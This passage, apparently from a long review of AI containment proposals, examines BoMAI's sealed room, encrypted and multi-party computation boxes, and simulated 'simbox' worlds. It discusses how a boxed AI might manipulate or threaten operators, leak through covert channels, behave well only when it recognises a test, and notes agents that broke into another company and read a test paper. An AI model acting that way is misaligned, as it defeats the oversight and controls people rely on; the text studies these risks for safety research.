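The third fact follows from a general limit on how misleading evidence can be. Cohen and colleagues treat all models that need more memory than μ as a single rival. If the prior favours μ over this rival by more than c to 1, the chance that the rival keeps overtaking μ for ever is less than 1 in c. Lowering β can make c arbitrarily large.

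### Evidence for the memory assumption

To show that experiments could provide evidence about the memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues looked at programs submitted to a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simple control tasks. For each task, they chose the neural network with the least memory among those that scored above the median, using the width of the widest hidden layer as a rough measure of memory. They measured the size of a task by how many numbers describe its state.

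The networks were generally wider for larger tasks. Across ten tasks, the width ranged from 8 for a pendulum described by three numbers to 1,600 for a walking robot described by 24.

This is weak support, and Cohen and colleagues say it does not settle the matter. An easier version of the same walking task also has 24 numbers, but its network was only 400 wide, so width depends on difficulty as well as size. The networks also mostly learn which action to take, whereas the assumption is about programs that predict what will happen. A closer test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it, but Cohen and colleagues found no existing data of that kind.

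The intuition behind the assumption also supports only part of it. Modelling both the room and the outside world probably does take more memory than modelling the room alone. But a model can also fail to be benign because its predicted reward corresponds to nothing recognisable, and it is less clear why such a model should need extra memory.

### A guarantee without a date

The theorems describe eventual behavior, with no bound on how many episodes it takes to get there. The bound on consulting the mentor is explicit, but it is useless for estimating how long this will take. If μ and the mentor's policy each had a prior weight of one in a trillion, which is generous for a model that has to include the whole world, the bound would be 10²⁴ times η × Ent(w).

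Cohen and colleagues argue informally that, in the early period, BoMAI should quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, which the mentor can demonstrate repeatedly. Because BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, it should learn this long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans there. That seems plausible for a simple lesson, but the stored-number model also fits every demonstration.

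In the discussion, Cohen considered having the mentor lead all the early episodes. He found that, for the version of the proof he was then using, this would remove only part of the risk. BoMAI can learn the consequences of its own policy only by following it, so the longer the mentor leads, the later BoMAI's predictions of those consequences become reliable.

One commenter questioned whether the special prior was needed. If a bad model leads BoMAI to tamper with the memory, either the model's predictions come true or the model loses weight, so an inaccurate model can cause trouble only a finite number of times. An ordinary learner might therefore also become safe in the limit, if nothing irreversible happened first. Cohen replied that he wanted the dangerous predictions corrected without anyone having to test them. That is the right aim for a system whose first mistake might be irreversible,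 but the theorem does not show that BoMAI achieves it, since the theorem permits any finite number of harmful episodes.

Dai and the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that the program with the highest weight might contain simulated intelligent beings, who would predict the operator accurately until BoMAI relied on them and then give false predictions that served their own ends. Cohen estimated a chance of about one in five that such programs would dominate his original prior at some stage, and conceded that this was very high. That prior penalised slow programs, and the published one penalises memory use instead. The published theorem excludes these programs too, but only in the limit and only if they need more memory than μ.

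Nobody can run BoMAI as written. It would have to simulate the entire world and a huge number of alternatives, then compare every possible sequence of messages. Even with two possible messages per step and 100 steps, there are about 10³⁰ sequences. Cohen and colleagues compare their algorithm to minimax, the theoretical method for perfect play in games such as chess. Minimax came before practical programs like AlphaZero. Cohen suggests that a practical version of BoMAI could search a sample of plans instead of all of them, but he acknowledges that each approximation might break the safety argument and would need its own analysis.

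### Whether the room would hold

Cohen and colleagues describe a room that they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box inside two nested concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum between the layers and a Faraday cage around the outside. The computer is built into the inner concrete wall, so the operator can see the screen but cannot reach the machine. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job less dangerous than a coal miner's or an astronaut's.

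The paper claims that the room's builders could keep what the operator can signal to the outside below a chosen number of bits, but not that the room is perfectly sealed. The argument assumes that information travels only by vibration, moving matter, light or gravitational waves. It also assumes that the operator cannot start a nuclear reaction with their body and clothes, or control any particles they emit that pass through glass. The weakest point is the solid support under the glass box, because it carries vibrations. The paper suggests damping these and adding noise, but leaves the engineering unsolved.

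A commenter on Cohen's post objected that the room also contains a computer with a power supply and cooling, and that there may be unknown ways of sending information. Cohen replied to the second point that people would shut BoMAI down or change the room if they discovered such a channel. This would not help if BoMAI discovered it first.

A leak would do more damage in BoMAI's box than in an ordinary one. If BoMAI could affect the outside world during an episode, outside events could change its reward, so it would have a reason to act there as well as the means. OpenAI's agents were in that position in July 2026, when they broke into another company while their tasks were still open. Cohen accepts that the box must be secure for the agent to lack goals in the outside world.

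### What the operator carries out

Even in a perfect room, BoMAI has an incentive to influence the operator. Cohen confirmed in the discussion that it would manipulate the operator into giving it the maximum reward if it could. Partly because of objections like this, he changed his original description of the agent from "benign" to "unambitious".

Dai worried that BoMAI, to earn high rewards, might instil a world view so compelling that the operator would want to spread it after going home, and that bad ideas could do lasting harm to humanity if they were persuasive enough. Cohen replied that BoMAI would not be trying to cause this, and that such an outcome is improbable unless something is aiming for it. He also proposed that a second person watch the operator for signs of hypnosis and be able to end the episode. Dai answered that if people kept adjusting the design after each manipulation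 and trying again, they would be more likely to encounter a catastrophic one.

Cohen's reply is a good answer to the worry about elaborate schemes for taking over the world, since these rarely happen by accident. It is less convincing about ordinary mistakes, because BoMAI has no incentive either to cause or to prevent harm outside the room. If an operator rewards an impressive design for a chemical plant, BoMAI gains nothing by disclosing a flaw that will later make the plant explode.

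Cohen and colleagues take threats more seriously than deception. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward, and it would have no reason to prevent the damage after receiving the reward. They answer that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing once outside. But the operator may not know which of their actions would carry out the threat, and doing nothing also means giving up any useful advice BoMAI provided.

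The more routine difficulty is that BoMAI earns its reward for answers that seem correct to the operator, whether or not they are. Cohen and colleagues propose using the next episode to ask for the best argument that the last proposal will fail, so that operators gradually become better judges. Dai objected that BoMAI would design this argument to convince too, so the operator would have to check it as well, and the number of arguments to check would grow exponentially.

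The 2021 paper describes two variants that address this but proves no theorems about them. One puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. The hope is that false arguments will convince people less often when a capable opponent attacks those arguments.

In the other variant, the operator gives the agent no reward. At the end of each episode the operator reads a description of some event and states a probability, c, that it will happen. The agent's score is log c if the event happens and log(1 − c) if it does not. The agent tries to maximise its expected score, so it does best by making the operator a better forecaster. It predicts how events will turn out assuming that its own messages do not affect them, so it has no reason to rig them. This variant still needs the room, because without it the agent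 would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with something that forecasts better.

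## Running the AI under encryption

Cohen's room works only if its walls stop every physical signal that could carry information. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) proposed letting the signals out but ensuring they reveal nothing about what the AI is doing. The AI would run under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it and return an encrypted result. Craig Gentry had recently shown that such encryption is possible if a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is too hard to solve in practice.

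Christiano imagines a self-improving AI called Hal. Hal is probably dangerous, but it is clever enough to design a safe AI if people give it information about the world and a couple of hours to run. The scheme is meant to extract only that design from Hal.

### From the keys to the message

1. The operators generate a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but decryption requires the private key, which the operators keep well away from the machine that will run Hal.
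2. They encrypt Hal's code, together with all the information they want Hal to have.
3. The machine runs the encrypted code for a fixed time. Everything it handles, including Hal's output, stays encrypted.
4. Hal may put the code of one successor in its output. The operators then destroy Hal.
5. A verifier, which is a simple fixed program, tests the successor while it is still encrypted. The result is a single encrypted bit, and the operators decrypt only that bit.
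6. If the successor failed, they do nothing more. If it passed, they run it under encryption and decrypt the one message it produces.

Some readers objected that encryption of this kind protects data, not programs. Christiano replied that a program is data for an interpreter, the software that carries out a program's instructions. The machine runs an ordinary, public interpreter, with Hal's code as the encrypted input.

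The same box could serve more modest purposes. If a problem has only one correct answer and a program can check it, the verifier can release the answer if it is right and nothing otherwise. Hal can then choose only whether to answer. But if a problem has several correct answers, Hal can influence people by choosing among them.

### A calculation on encrypted bits

A simple scheme for encrypting single bits shows how a computer can work on data it cannot read. The secret key is an odd number, here 101. To encrypt a bit, the owner adds it to a random multiple of 101 and a small random even number. To decrypt the result, the owner divides it by 101. The remainder is odd if the bit is 1 and even if it is 0.

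| Step | Number the computer handles | Remainder after dividing by 101 | Decrypted bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt 1 as 7 × 101 + 4 + 1 | 712 | 5 | 1 |
| Encrypt 1 as 12 × 101 + 2 + 1 | 1,215 | 3 | 1 |
| Add the two numbers | 1,927 | 8 | 0 |
| Multiply the two numbers | 865,080 | 15 | 1 |

The computer needs only the numbers in the second column. Adding them performs the logical operation XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. Multiplying them performs AND, which gives 1 if both are. With these two operations and a constant 1, a computer can carry out any calculation of fixed length.

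This example is insecure because anyone with a few of these numbers could find 101 by trial and error. Practical schemes use far larger numbers, and most rely on a different problem called learning with errors, according to the security firm Zellic.

The example also shows why the method is slow. The remainders grow with each multiplication, and once they pass 101 the answer can be wrong. If the computer multiplies 865,080 by a third encrypted 1 whose remainder is 7, the new remainder should be 105, but dividing by 101 leaves 4, which decrypts to 0 instead of 1. Practical schemes have a similar problem, which they handle by repeatedly refreshing the encrypted data in a slow step called bootstrapping.

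### What the encryption guarantees

If the encryption is sound, running Hal has no effect on its surroundings that a harmless program of the same length would not also have. Otherwise, an observer could use the difference to tell which of the two encrypted programs was running, and sound encryption prevents anyone from doing this in a feasible amount of time. The machine still produces heat and radio noise, but they carry no usable trace of what Hal computes. Observers learn only the program's length and how long it ran, both of which the operators can fix in advance.

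The guarantee ends at decryption, so it does not make the successor's message safe to read or act on. It also gives Hal no reason to cooperate. One commenter suggested that Hal's best choice might be to produce nothing, in the hope that people would try again with a similar AI and more resources.

Encryption also hides Hal from its own operators, so they could not monitor its reasoning as OpenAI does. They would have to build any checks into the encrypted program beforehand, or decrypt its records and read text that the superintelligence may have written with them in mind. The AI also could not use ordinary tools. Encryption would have prevented an agent from exploiting OpenAI's package service, but only by preventing it from installing packages at all.

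### The verifier

The scheme depends on a test for whether a successor AI is safe, and nobody has one. The first commenter on Christiano's post, apparently Yudkowsky, thought it very unlikely that people would ever be able to verify that an AI supplied by a hostile superintelligence was safe while still being unable to build a safe AI themselves. The proofs he had in mind would show that an AI built by trusted programmers kept their good intentions as it modified itself. He thought that checking a finished AI supplied by a hostile one would take much stronger methods.

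Christiano replied that people were very unlikely to build a safe AI before a hostile one. He also thought the verifier's task was easier than it looked, because Hal could supply a proof that the successor was safe. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and the verifier would not have to judge arbitrary programs, which no method can do in every case. But somebody would still have to define safety in a formal language, which Christiano conceded might be as hard as the original problem.

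Events have so far supported Christiano about the order, since laboratories have built agents that break into other companies' computers before anyone can prove that an advanced AI is safe. This makes a box more desirable, but it also means that his box has no verifier.

An approximate test would not be enough. The verifier can reject some safe successors, but it must never accept a dangerous one, because Hal may be searching for the cases it gets wrong. Even a test that wrongly accepts only one program in a trillion would probably fail against an AI that can examine trillions of candidates.

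### Hardware, keys and unproven mathematics

Several readers thought Hal might send a signal through the hardware, for example by varying its processor's radio noise or the length of its pauses. Christiano answered that an encrypted program cannot pause, since the machine performs the same operations whatever the program is doing. Leaks from the machine don't matter, because it never holds the private key. This is a strong reply, and it also covers many software faults. A bug in the code that runs Hal might corrupt its answer but could not reveal what Hal was computing.

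The weak point is the equipment that generates the keys, encrypts Hal and decrypts the result. Christiano acknowledged that this equipment might leak the private key as radiation. He suggested doing these steps on a quantum computer, which he thought could probably prevent this.

Whoever holds the private key is a further risk, because they can decrypt everything. One reader expected that somebody would eventually look at a rejected answer out of curiosity. Christiano agreed that this was a problem, but said it arises as soon as someone has designed a dangerous AI, because anyone with the code could run it without a box. He hoped that cryptographers would find a way to destroy the original key and leave a limited one that could decrypt only an approved output.

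*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* proposes splitting the key among several custodians, who would watch the AI's inputs and outputs and destroy their shares if it behaved badly. If it took five of nine shares to use the key, any five custodians could cut the AI off, but any five could also release it, as could a thief who stole five shares. Ordinary uses of this encryption have the same problem. *Does FHE deserve this much attention?* reports that many blockchain systems that use it still rely on committees to manage keys and decrypt results.

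Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems underlying the encryption are hard to solve. A proof would settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. New schemes sometimes fail. Olejnik describes one in which the random noise meant to hide the secret could disappear during encoding, so anyone could usually compute the private key from the public one. That failure does not show the standard schemes are weak, but a superintelligence might find a flaw that people have missed.

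Christiano replied that if the encryption turned out to be weak, people would have lost only a little time by using it. This is true if they would have run Hal anyway, but if they ran Hal only because they trusted the box, they would have lost much more.

### The cost in 2026

In 2010 Christiano guessed that an encrypted program might run a couple of billion times slower, even on dedicated hardware, though he expected large improvements. Kun (2024) put the slowdown at a million times or more for a program run one encrypted logical operation at a time. Neural networks slow down much less, because they consist mainly of additions and multiplications and one encrypted object can hold thousands of numbers.

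In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), Fan, Chen and colleagues ran a language model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Processing an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens took 366 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier method. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for the same model and prompt length to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight, which is less than four times as fast with eight times the hardware.

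Without encryption, this step would probably take around 10 milliseconds. An H100 can read the model's roughly 16 billion bytes of parameters from memory in about 5 milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes a similar time. On this rough estimate, encryption slows the model by a factor of nearly 10,000 in the faster system and nearly 40,000 in the slower one.

*FHE can't save us* (2024) gives an overhead of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times, which fits these results. Its formula doesn't fit them, because it has the overhead doubling with each further operation in a sequence. By that formula, a model with 32 layers would take far too much computation to run, but Fan and colleagues ran one in about six minutes.

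Even so, the experiments are far from running a boxed superintelligence. *Cachemir* (2026), which covers generating text as well as reading a prompt, also tested models of up to 8 billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model would be 125 times as large. If the running time grew in proportion, one H100 with enough memory would need more than three hours to read a prompt of about a hundred words. Hal's couple of hours of thinking would take more than two years at a ten-thousandfold slowdown on the same hardware.

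These figures probably understate the computation a box would need. Fan and colleagues encrypt the user's prompt but leave the model's parameters readable. A box would have to encrypt the parameters too, and multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one. Many large models also save time by using only some of their parameters for each token. An encrypted model would have to use all of them, because skipping some would reveal which ones it needed. Kun's general rule is that an encrypted program always takes as long as its worst case. Hal would also have to improve itself under encryption, and training a model takes far more computation than asking it a question.

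More efficient methods may continue to cut the cost, as they did between these experiments. *FHE can't save us* argues that laboratories are unlikely to accept even a tenfold increase in the cost of training. In the discussion *AI safety bounty for practical homomorphic encryption*, Christiano similarly called a tenfold increase hard to justify and expected cheaper shielding to deal with stray signals. He also thought these signals were a minor part of the danger, since companies would deploy AI in ways that let it cause trouble long before anyone needed a box this strict. He still considers the cryptography in his 2010 post sound but no longer endorses the proposal.

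### Terrisse's search for perfect secrecy

Lysandre Terrisse has tried to remove the unproven mathematics and most of the slowdown. His December 2023 plan relied on Min Liang's form of homomorphic encryption for quantum computers, which appeared to offer perfect secrecy, meaning that the encrypted data reveals nothing about its contents even to somebody with unlimited computing power. Programs would run at most three times slower, but only on a quantum computer. Terrisse expected that a superintelligence would still find a flaw in the finished box about 95 per cent of the time, but thought the other 5 per cent made it worth building.

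Terrisse found a flaw within months. One operation flips a bit only if a second bit is 1. If the operation left the encrypted data unchanged, the second bit was 0. The machine could detect this and so obtain information about the program without the key.

*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Terrisse, 2026) replaces the quantum scheme with secure multi-party computation, a method from the 1980s that works on ordinary computers. The method splits every number into shares held by at least three machines, and no single share reveals anything about the number. To hide the number 5, the owner picks a random line that equals 5 at x = 0, such as 5 + 2x, and gives the three machines its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 9 and 11. To hide 3, the owner might use 3 + 4x, which gives them 7, 11 and 15.

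Each machine adds its own two numbers, and the results are 14, 20 and 26. These lie on the line 8 + 6x, whose value at x = 0 is 8, the sum of the hidden numbers. Any two points are enough to find a random line's value at x = 0, but one point alone gives no information about it. (Real protocols use a finite set of numbers, so that every line can be equally likely.) Multiplication produces a curve instead of a line, and the machines have to exchange messages to get back to a line.

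The guarantee no longer depends on an unproven assumption, but it does depend on each machine's numbers not reaching the others. Researchers have confirmed covert channels that reach 87.5 metres, so Terrisse recommends placing the machines at least a kilometre apart, each in its own secure building.

That distance makes the low overhead doubtful. In Terrisse's demonstration, a simple grid simulation ran three times slower than normal, but all three machines were simulated as lists in one computer's memory. A message takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, and an ordinary processor runs several thousand steps in that time. The machines can combine messages for parallel calculations, which suits neural networks, but they have to wait whenever one multiplication depends on the result of the previous one.

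An efficient encrypted box could also do harm. Terrisse worries that people might use one to train a superintelligence on rented computers without the owners or the authorities knowing.

### How many bits to let out

A reader of the 2023 plan asked why anyone would run a superintelligence in a box that lets nothing out, and whether letting out 2¹⁶ (65,536) bits might be safe. Terrisse thought this was far too many. It is enough for 8,192 characters of English text at eight bits each, which leaves the AI plenty of room to argue for its release. Terrisse expected even 256 bits, or 32 characters, to be too many, however carefully people examined them.

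Neither number comes from a calculation. As with a low-bandwidth oracle, the danger depends on both the number of bits and what people do with them. Terrisse would prefer to decrypt nothing, and not to run a superintelligence at all. The box is for people who would run one anyway, and its only purpose is to stop the AI from destroying the world.

Christiano wanted a useful result, so his box has to let out more information. The verifier's verdict is one bit, but the scheme doesn't limit the length of the successor's message. If the verifier made a mistake, people would read a message, possibly a very long one, from an AI that Hal had designed.

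## Putting the AI in a simulated world

A simulated world is meant to let an AI's operators watch everything it does, which encryption prevents, without letting it act directly on anything outside the simulation. If the AI behaves well there for long enough, the operators consider giving it access to the real world.

### Chalmers's leakproof world

David Chalmers presented the idea in a 2009 talk and published it the following year. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, he thought the most plausible route to an AI above the human level was simulated evolution inside a virtual world that people create and monitor. He also thought it was the safest, because people could control the results by keeping the AI in that world. One of his conditions was that the laws of the virtual world ensure that nothing an inhabitant did could lead outside. He called this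 "no red pills", after the pill that lets a character leave the simulated world in the film *The Matrix*.

By 2010 Chalmers had concluded that a fully leakproof simulated world is impossible, or at least pointless. People would build such a world to learn from it, but as soon as they look at it, information passes from the simulation to them and affects what they do. They could prevent this by never looking, but then they would learn nothing from the simulation.

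The people watching the simulation can also release the AI. If it could talk to them, it might offer to cure diseases or end poverty in return for its release. Banning conversation would not remove this danger, because an AI that had read human writing could work out how people think and then behave in whatever way would persuade the observers to let it out.

Chalmers therefore wanted to stop information leaking in as well as out. The operators should not talk to the AI or tell it about themselves, and they should remove any sign that somebody designed its world. They cannot remove every sign, because the design reflects its makers. A superintelligence might even try to influence possible designers without any evidence that they existed.

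Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world would almost certainly succeed. He was more hopeful about the first systems at or somewhat above human level, which people could probably observe for a while without giving them control over anything real. If these systems seemed benign, the operators could lower the barriers in stages, beginning with limited conversation. He doubted Yampolskiy's view that a confined AI should never be released. He argued that somebody will probably build an unconfined AI eventually, and that it would be better if the first one were benign.

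Chalmers also described a way to build the world that takes less computing power and that many video games use. One process simulates the physics and a separate process runs the minds. An inhabitant who dissected a body would find no working brain in it, and Chalmers expected the inhabitants to conclude that mind and matter are separate. They would also find it hard to improve their own minds, because they couldn't access the process running them from inside their world. This would slow progress inside the simulation but give the operators more time to study each system before it changed.

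### Cannell's simbox

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposed a much more detailed plan in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022). He calls his simulated world a "simbox", short for simulation sandbox. Engineers already use simulations to test cars and nuclear weapons, and he thinks it would be reckless to test a powerful AI anywhere else.

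Cannell expects human-level AI to learn much as a child does, so that its knowledge and much of its character depend on where it grows up. A design that would be dangerous if it learned from the internet could then be harmless if it grew up in a fantasy world without computers. The simbox is a way to compare designs, by which he means learning systems together with their built-in drives. It works roughly as follows:

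1. Writers create a world with primitive technology, including its history, beliefs and system of magic. The simplest version could be a text adventure run by a language model. Later ones would resemble Minecraft, and the most elaborate would look real.
2. Agents that share a proposed design grow up in this world, where they have to cooperate and compete to survive.
3. The world puts them in situations where their choices matter a great deal to others. Panels of human judges score how well each agent serves the others' interests, and developers train simple AI tools to predict the judges' scores so that they can assess many more cases.
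4. The agents never learn their scores, or that anyone is scoring them, so they cannot learn to please the judges. Most agents live and die in the simulation, and little more than their scores leaves it.
5. The developers revise the design and try again, in larger worlds as the results improve.
6. Once a design has done well enough, they use it to train a new agent in the real world.

In the simulated world, magic replaces technology. It gives the agents a difficult puzzle that rewards intelligence, and it can imitate dangerous inventions, such as a doomsday weapon, without teaching the agents how real ones work.

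In the last and largest tests, one agent gains supreme power over its world. It can then sacrifice its own life to revive all the other agents and give them lasting power, or it can rule forever to their detriment. The developers could also show the other agents, living and dead, the worlds that different winners had made and ask which they would prefer to live in. These tests let developers examine how an agent behaves once nobody in its world can stop it, which ordinary tests rarely allow.

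Cannell's agents start out selfish. He thinks an agent needs a drive to increase its power over the future to learn at all, and he wants this drive to give way to concern for others as the agent matures. A sound design might therefore produce young agents that score badly, so the judges would have to assess each design at several ages.

### The cost of one more training run

Cannell argues that all this testing could add very little to the cost of developing AI. Suppose developers need 50 training runs to find a good design. If they do them all in simulated worlds, they need only one extra run outside, which would add about 2 per cent.

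He estimates that the extra run would take 10²⁵ operations, assuming that a brain-sized AI performs 10¹⁶ operations a second and needs 30 years of experience, or about 10⁹ seconds. In a later discussion, he estimated that this would take a single high-end chip about 300 years, or cost less than $10 million. He assumes that simulating the world takes little computation compared with simulating the minds in it, which is plausible for a game but not for a detailed copy of our own world.

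The argument assumes that an agent can learn as much in a fantasy world as in ours. One reader objected that AI models train quickly because human civilisation has already produced the data, most of which agents in a sealed world could not use. They might first have to develop their own culture, which would be more like simulating a civilisation than training an agent.

Cannell answered that the agents would learn from experience, like AI systems that learn to play games. He expected them to need about 20 years of experience, which developers could spread over many copies running at once. People could write the simulated world's books and history in advance, as game studios already do.

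This answer is reasonable for the kind of AI Cannell had in mind. But the most capable systems in 2026 are language models trained on vast amounts of human text, and Cannell thought the 2022 versions of such models were unlikely to reach human-level intelligence. A language model trained only on the library of a fantasy kingdom would probably be far less capable than one trained on the internet. A laboratory that builds language models would therefore have to run simulated experiments in addition to its ordinary ones, which would cost much more than one extra run.

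### Switching off a world

Revising a design over many runs also means shutting down many simulated worlds. Chalmers thought that if the inhabitants of a simulation were conscious, switching it off would be a form of genocide. He suggested that the operators could instead slow it down while they worked on other systems in other worlds.

Cannell proposes saving every agent that might matter morally and reviving it in a safer future. He estimates that storing a 10-terabyte mind costs about $100 a year. Storing 1,000 agents from each of 50 runs would cost $5 million a year, or less if similar minds shared most of their data. He would also like to avoid or fake pain where possible, though this may be difficult in a world built to test how agents treat each other when survival is hard. In the meantime, he gives more weight to the risk of losing control of the future to a selfish AI.

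### Why the agents might not suspect anything

Cannell argues that agents in a simbox would be less able than we are to discover that they lived in a simulation. They would have no words or concepts for computers, programs or simulations. Their senses would have developed in their own world and they would have nothing more realistic to compare it with, so even cartoonish physics would look normal to them.

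Cannell also argues that great intelligence achieves little without the knowledge that a technological civilisation accumulates. If Einstein had grown up in a village in 400 BCE, he might at best have become another Plato, but would more probably have been a farmer. Cannell accepts that a superintelligence might work out roughly what the outside world is like from a single short lifetime of experience. But he thinks this would take about as much computing power as a whole civilisation, and that the operators would notice.

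These reasons are fairly persuasive for agents at about the human level. Cannell does not extend them to an AI that is somewhat more capable than people and has read much of the internet. He thinks such an AI could be hard to contain, and he advises against putting it in a simbox.

He worries less about agents breaking out than about agents coming to believe that their lives are a test, with rewards or punishments after death. An agent that believes this has a selfish reason to behave well, so the judges cannot tell whether it cares about anyone else. They could inspect its thoughts to find out, but doing this for every important decision might take too many resources. Keeping agents ignorant of technology would not prevent such beliefs, since human societies have often formed them without knowing anything about computers.

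Cannell's remedy is to design the simulated world's belief systems carefully. The agents could have a religion without divine judgement, or one whose gods judge people by rules unrelated to kindness. He mentions the Aztec belief in a special paradise for people killed by lightning or drowning. He also takes some encouragement from Confucianism, which has little interest in an afterlife.

Two features of his own plan would give the agents good reason to suspect that somebody was running their world. He suggests that human-controlled characters might guide the first agents, which he calls "divine intervention". He would also run perhaps 100 copies of the same agent in 100 worlds and let them share what they learned, to save computer memory. Each copy would then learn almost 100 times faster than its own experience could explain, and memories from the other worlds might appear to it as dreams.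 Chalmers's rule against communication would at least exclude the human-controlled characters.

### A world without computers

In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, strongly supports testing in simboxes and wants people to start building the necessary software, but he objects to relying on the results. Keeping agents ignorant of computers makes escape harder, but it also makes their world differ from ours in a way that could matter a lot. The same training procedure might produce a kind agent in the simulation and a dangerous one outside.

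The agent that people finally release would also be a new one, with the same design as those the judges watched but trained on different experiences.

Suppose the agents in a simulated village learn to look after their neighbours. They might have learned to care about anything that can suffer, anything with a body, or anything that talks. These rules all lead to the same behaviour in the village, so every agent gets a high score. The rules would lead to very different behaviour in a world with chatbots and digital copies of people, and the village scores would not show which rule an agent had learned.

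In a reply that Byrnes includes in his post, Cannell compares the change to the difference between people born in the year 0 and those born in 2000. He thinks this difference has barely affected how well people care about each other, and that any useful method of making AI safe should be at least as robust as the human brain.

The comparison is reassuring about everyday kindness, but less so about powers that people in 2000 did not have either. An AI that learned it was software might want to copy itself or rewrite its own mind, and history offers no example of how a kind person behaves after gaining those abilities. People in both periods also had essentially the same kind of brain. Developers would use a simbox to find out whether a new design is as robust as that brain, so they cannot assume that it is.

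The designers could make the world more like ours, but some of the changes would also make it easier to recognise as a simulation:

| Addition to the world | What it might show | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|
| A large population with rival groups | How an agent treats outsiders | Little, if the designers can make the crowds convincing |
| Enormous natural resources | Whether its ambitions grow with its opportunities | The limits of the simulation, when it tries to use them all |
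| Working computers | What it does when it can copy or improve a mind | That its own world could be a program |
| Real human writing | How it would treat actual people | Who built the world, and how they think |

A reviewer of Cannell's proposal objected that a small village might be enough to detect many kinds of psychopath, but not to show how an AI treats outsiders. The reviewer added that an AI that grows up in a world with few resources may be less ambitious than it would be in ours. Cannell replied that large crowds need not take much computing power, because most of their members can be simple characters, as in games. That would make the world look bigger, though it might not show much about how an agent treats strangers who have minds of their own.

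Another reader asked how a simbox could test an AI that makes itself more intelligent. Cannell suggested that the developers could upgrade an agent during its life and present the change as the effect of a magic potion. This would show how the agent handled a sudden gain in ability. But the developers could test only improvements they already had, and an AI in the real world might invent others.

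Byrnes thinks the value of a simbox depends on how well its users understand what they are testing. If they have a theory of why a design should be safe, they can work out where the design is most likely to fail and build worlds that test for those failures. If they instead adjust a design until it passes, they have much less reason to expect it to behave well anywhere else. Cannell replied that developers may want a theory but will mostly have to settle for trial and error, which is how deep learning has advanced.

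Byrnes thinks this undersells the plan, because Cannell has fairly specific ideas about how his agents would become altruistic and how that process could go wrong. But he also thinks nobody yet understands the subject well enough to test every likely failure in a simulation. The moment when an agent first learns about computation is one of the most worrying and one of the riskiest to reproduce in a simbox. Byrnes would use the tests as "an extra layer of protection" on top of other reasons to expect good behaviour.

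### What a clean result is worth

Operators learn little from even a perfectly realistic simulation if a dangerous AI knows it is being tested and behaves well until they release it. Good behaviour in the simulation should therefore reassure them less if the AI was likely to recognise the test.

Suppose developers think there is a 20 per cent chance that their AI is dangerous. A dangerous AI recognises the test with probability p. If it does, it behaves well, and if it does not, it misbehaves. A safe AI always behaves well. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the AI is dangerous after a clean result is

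P(dangerous | clean) = 0.2p / (0.2p + 0.8)

| Chance that a dangerous AI recognises the test (p) | Chance that the AI is dangerous after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 11.1% |
| 0.9 | 18.4% |
| 1 | 20% |

If a dangerous AI would recognise nine tests in ten, a clean result lowers the developers' estimate that the AI is dangerous only from 20 to about 18 per cent. Even this calculation may overstate how much a clean result shows, because a dangerous AI might not misbehave in every test it fails to recognise. If it recognises half the tests (p = 0.5) and misbehaves in only 30 per cent of the others, the chance that it is dangerous after a clean result is 17.5 per cent instead of 11.1.

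Cannell wants to run many tests, which could help a great deal. Suppose p is 0.5 and a dangerous AI always misbehaves when fooled. If its chances of recognising each test are independent, ten clean results reduce the probability that it is dangerous to about one in 4,000. But the tests may all share a feature that reveals they are simulations, such as physics that is slightly too simple, so that the AI recognises either all ten or none. Ten clean results would then provide no more evidence than one, and the probability would stay at 11.1 per cent. More tests therefore help most when the worlds differ in the details that might reveal they are simulated.

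An AI may also be unsure whether it is in a test, and its behaviour then depends on what it stands to gain or lose. Suppose it would gain 9 points by seizing power in the real world and lose 1 point if the operators caught it trying this in a simulation. It would do best to act whenever it thought its world had more than a 10 per cent chance of being real, so even a fairly crude simulation might expose it. If it stood to gain 1 point and lose 9, it would wait until it was more than 90 per cent sure that its world was real.

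A patient AI that expects to be released soon is more like the second case, because it would lose a much better opportunity by acting early. A clean result from such an AI is therefore particularly weak evidence.

An AI might also continue to behave well after its release if it suspected that the apparent real world was another simulation. The operators could not rely on this for long, because the AI might eventually find evidence that nobody could plausibly have faked.

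### Language models already know about tests

Cannell's agents are supposed to be ignorant of simulations, but today's language models are trained on text that includes descriptions of films about simulated worlds, research papers on AI testing, and very probably discussions of proposals like his. Developers could try to filter this material out, but they would have to remove nearly everything about computers to make a model as ignorant as a simbox agent. The resulting model would be of little use to most of the people who now pay for language models.

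Models can also learn about a particular test, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 by reading the published paper on ExploitGym.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published an experiment that shows why evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) matters. They measured how often models took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task, and then trained the models to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting. The rate of covert actions by the model o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

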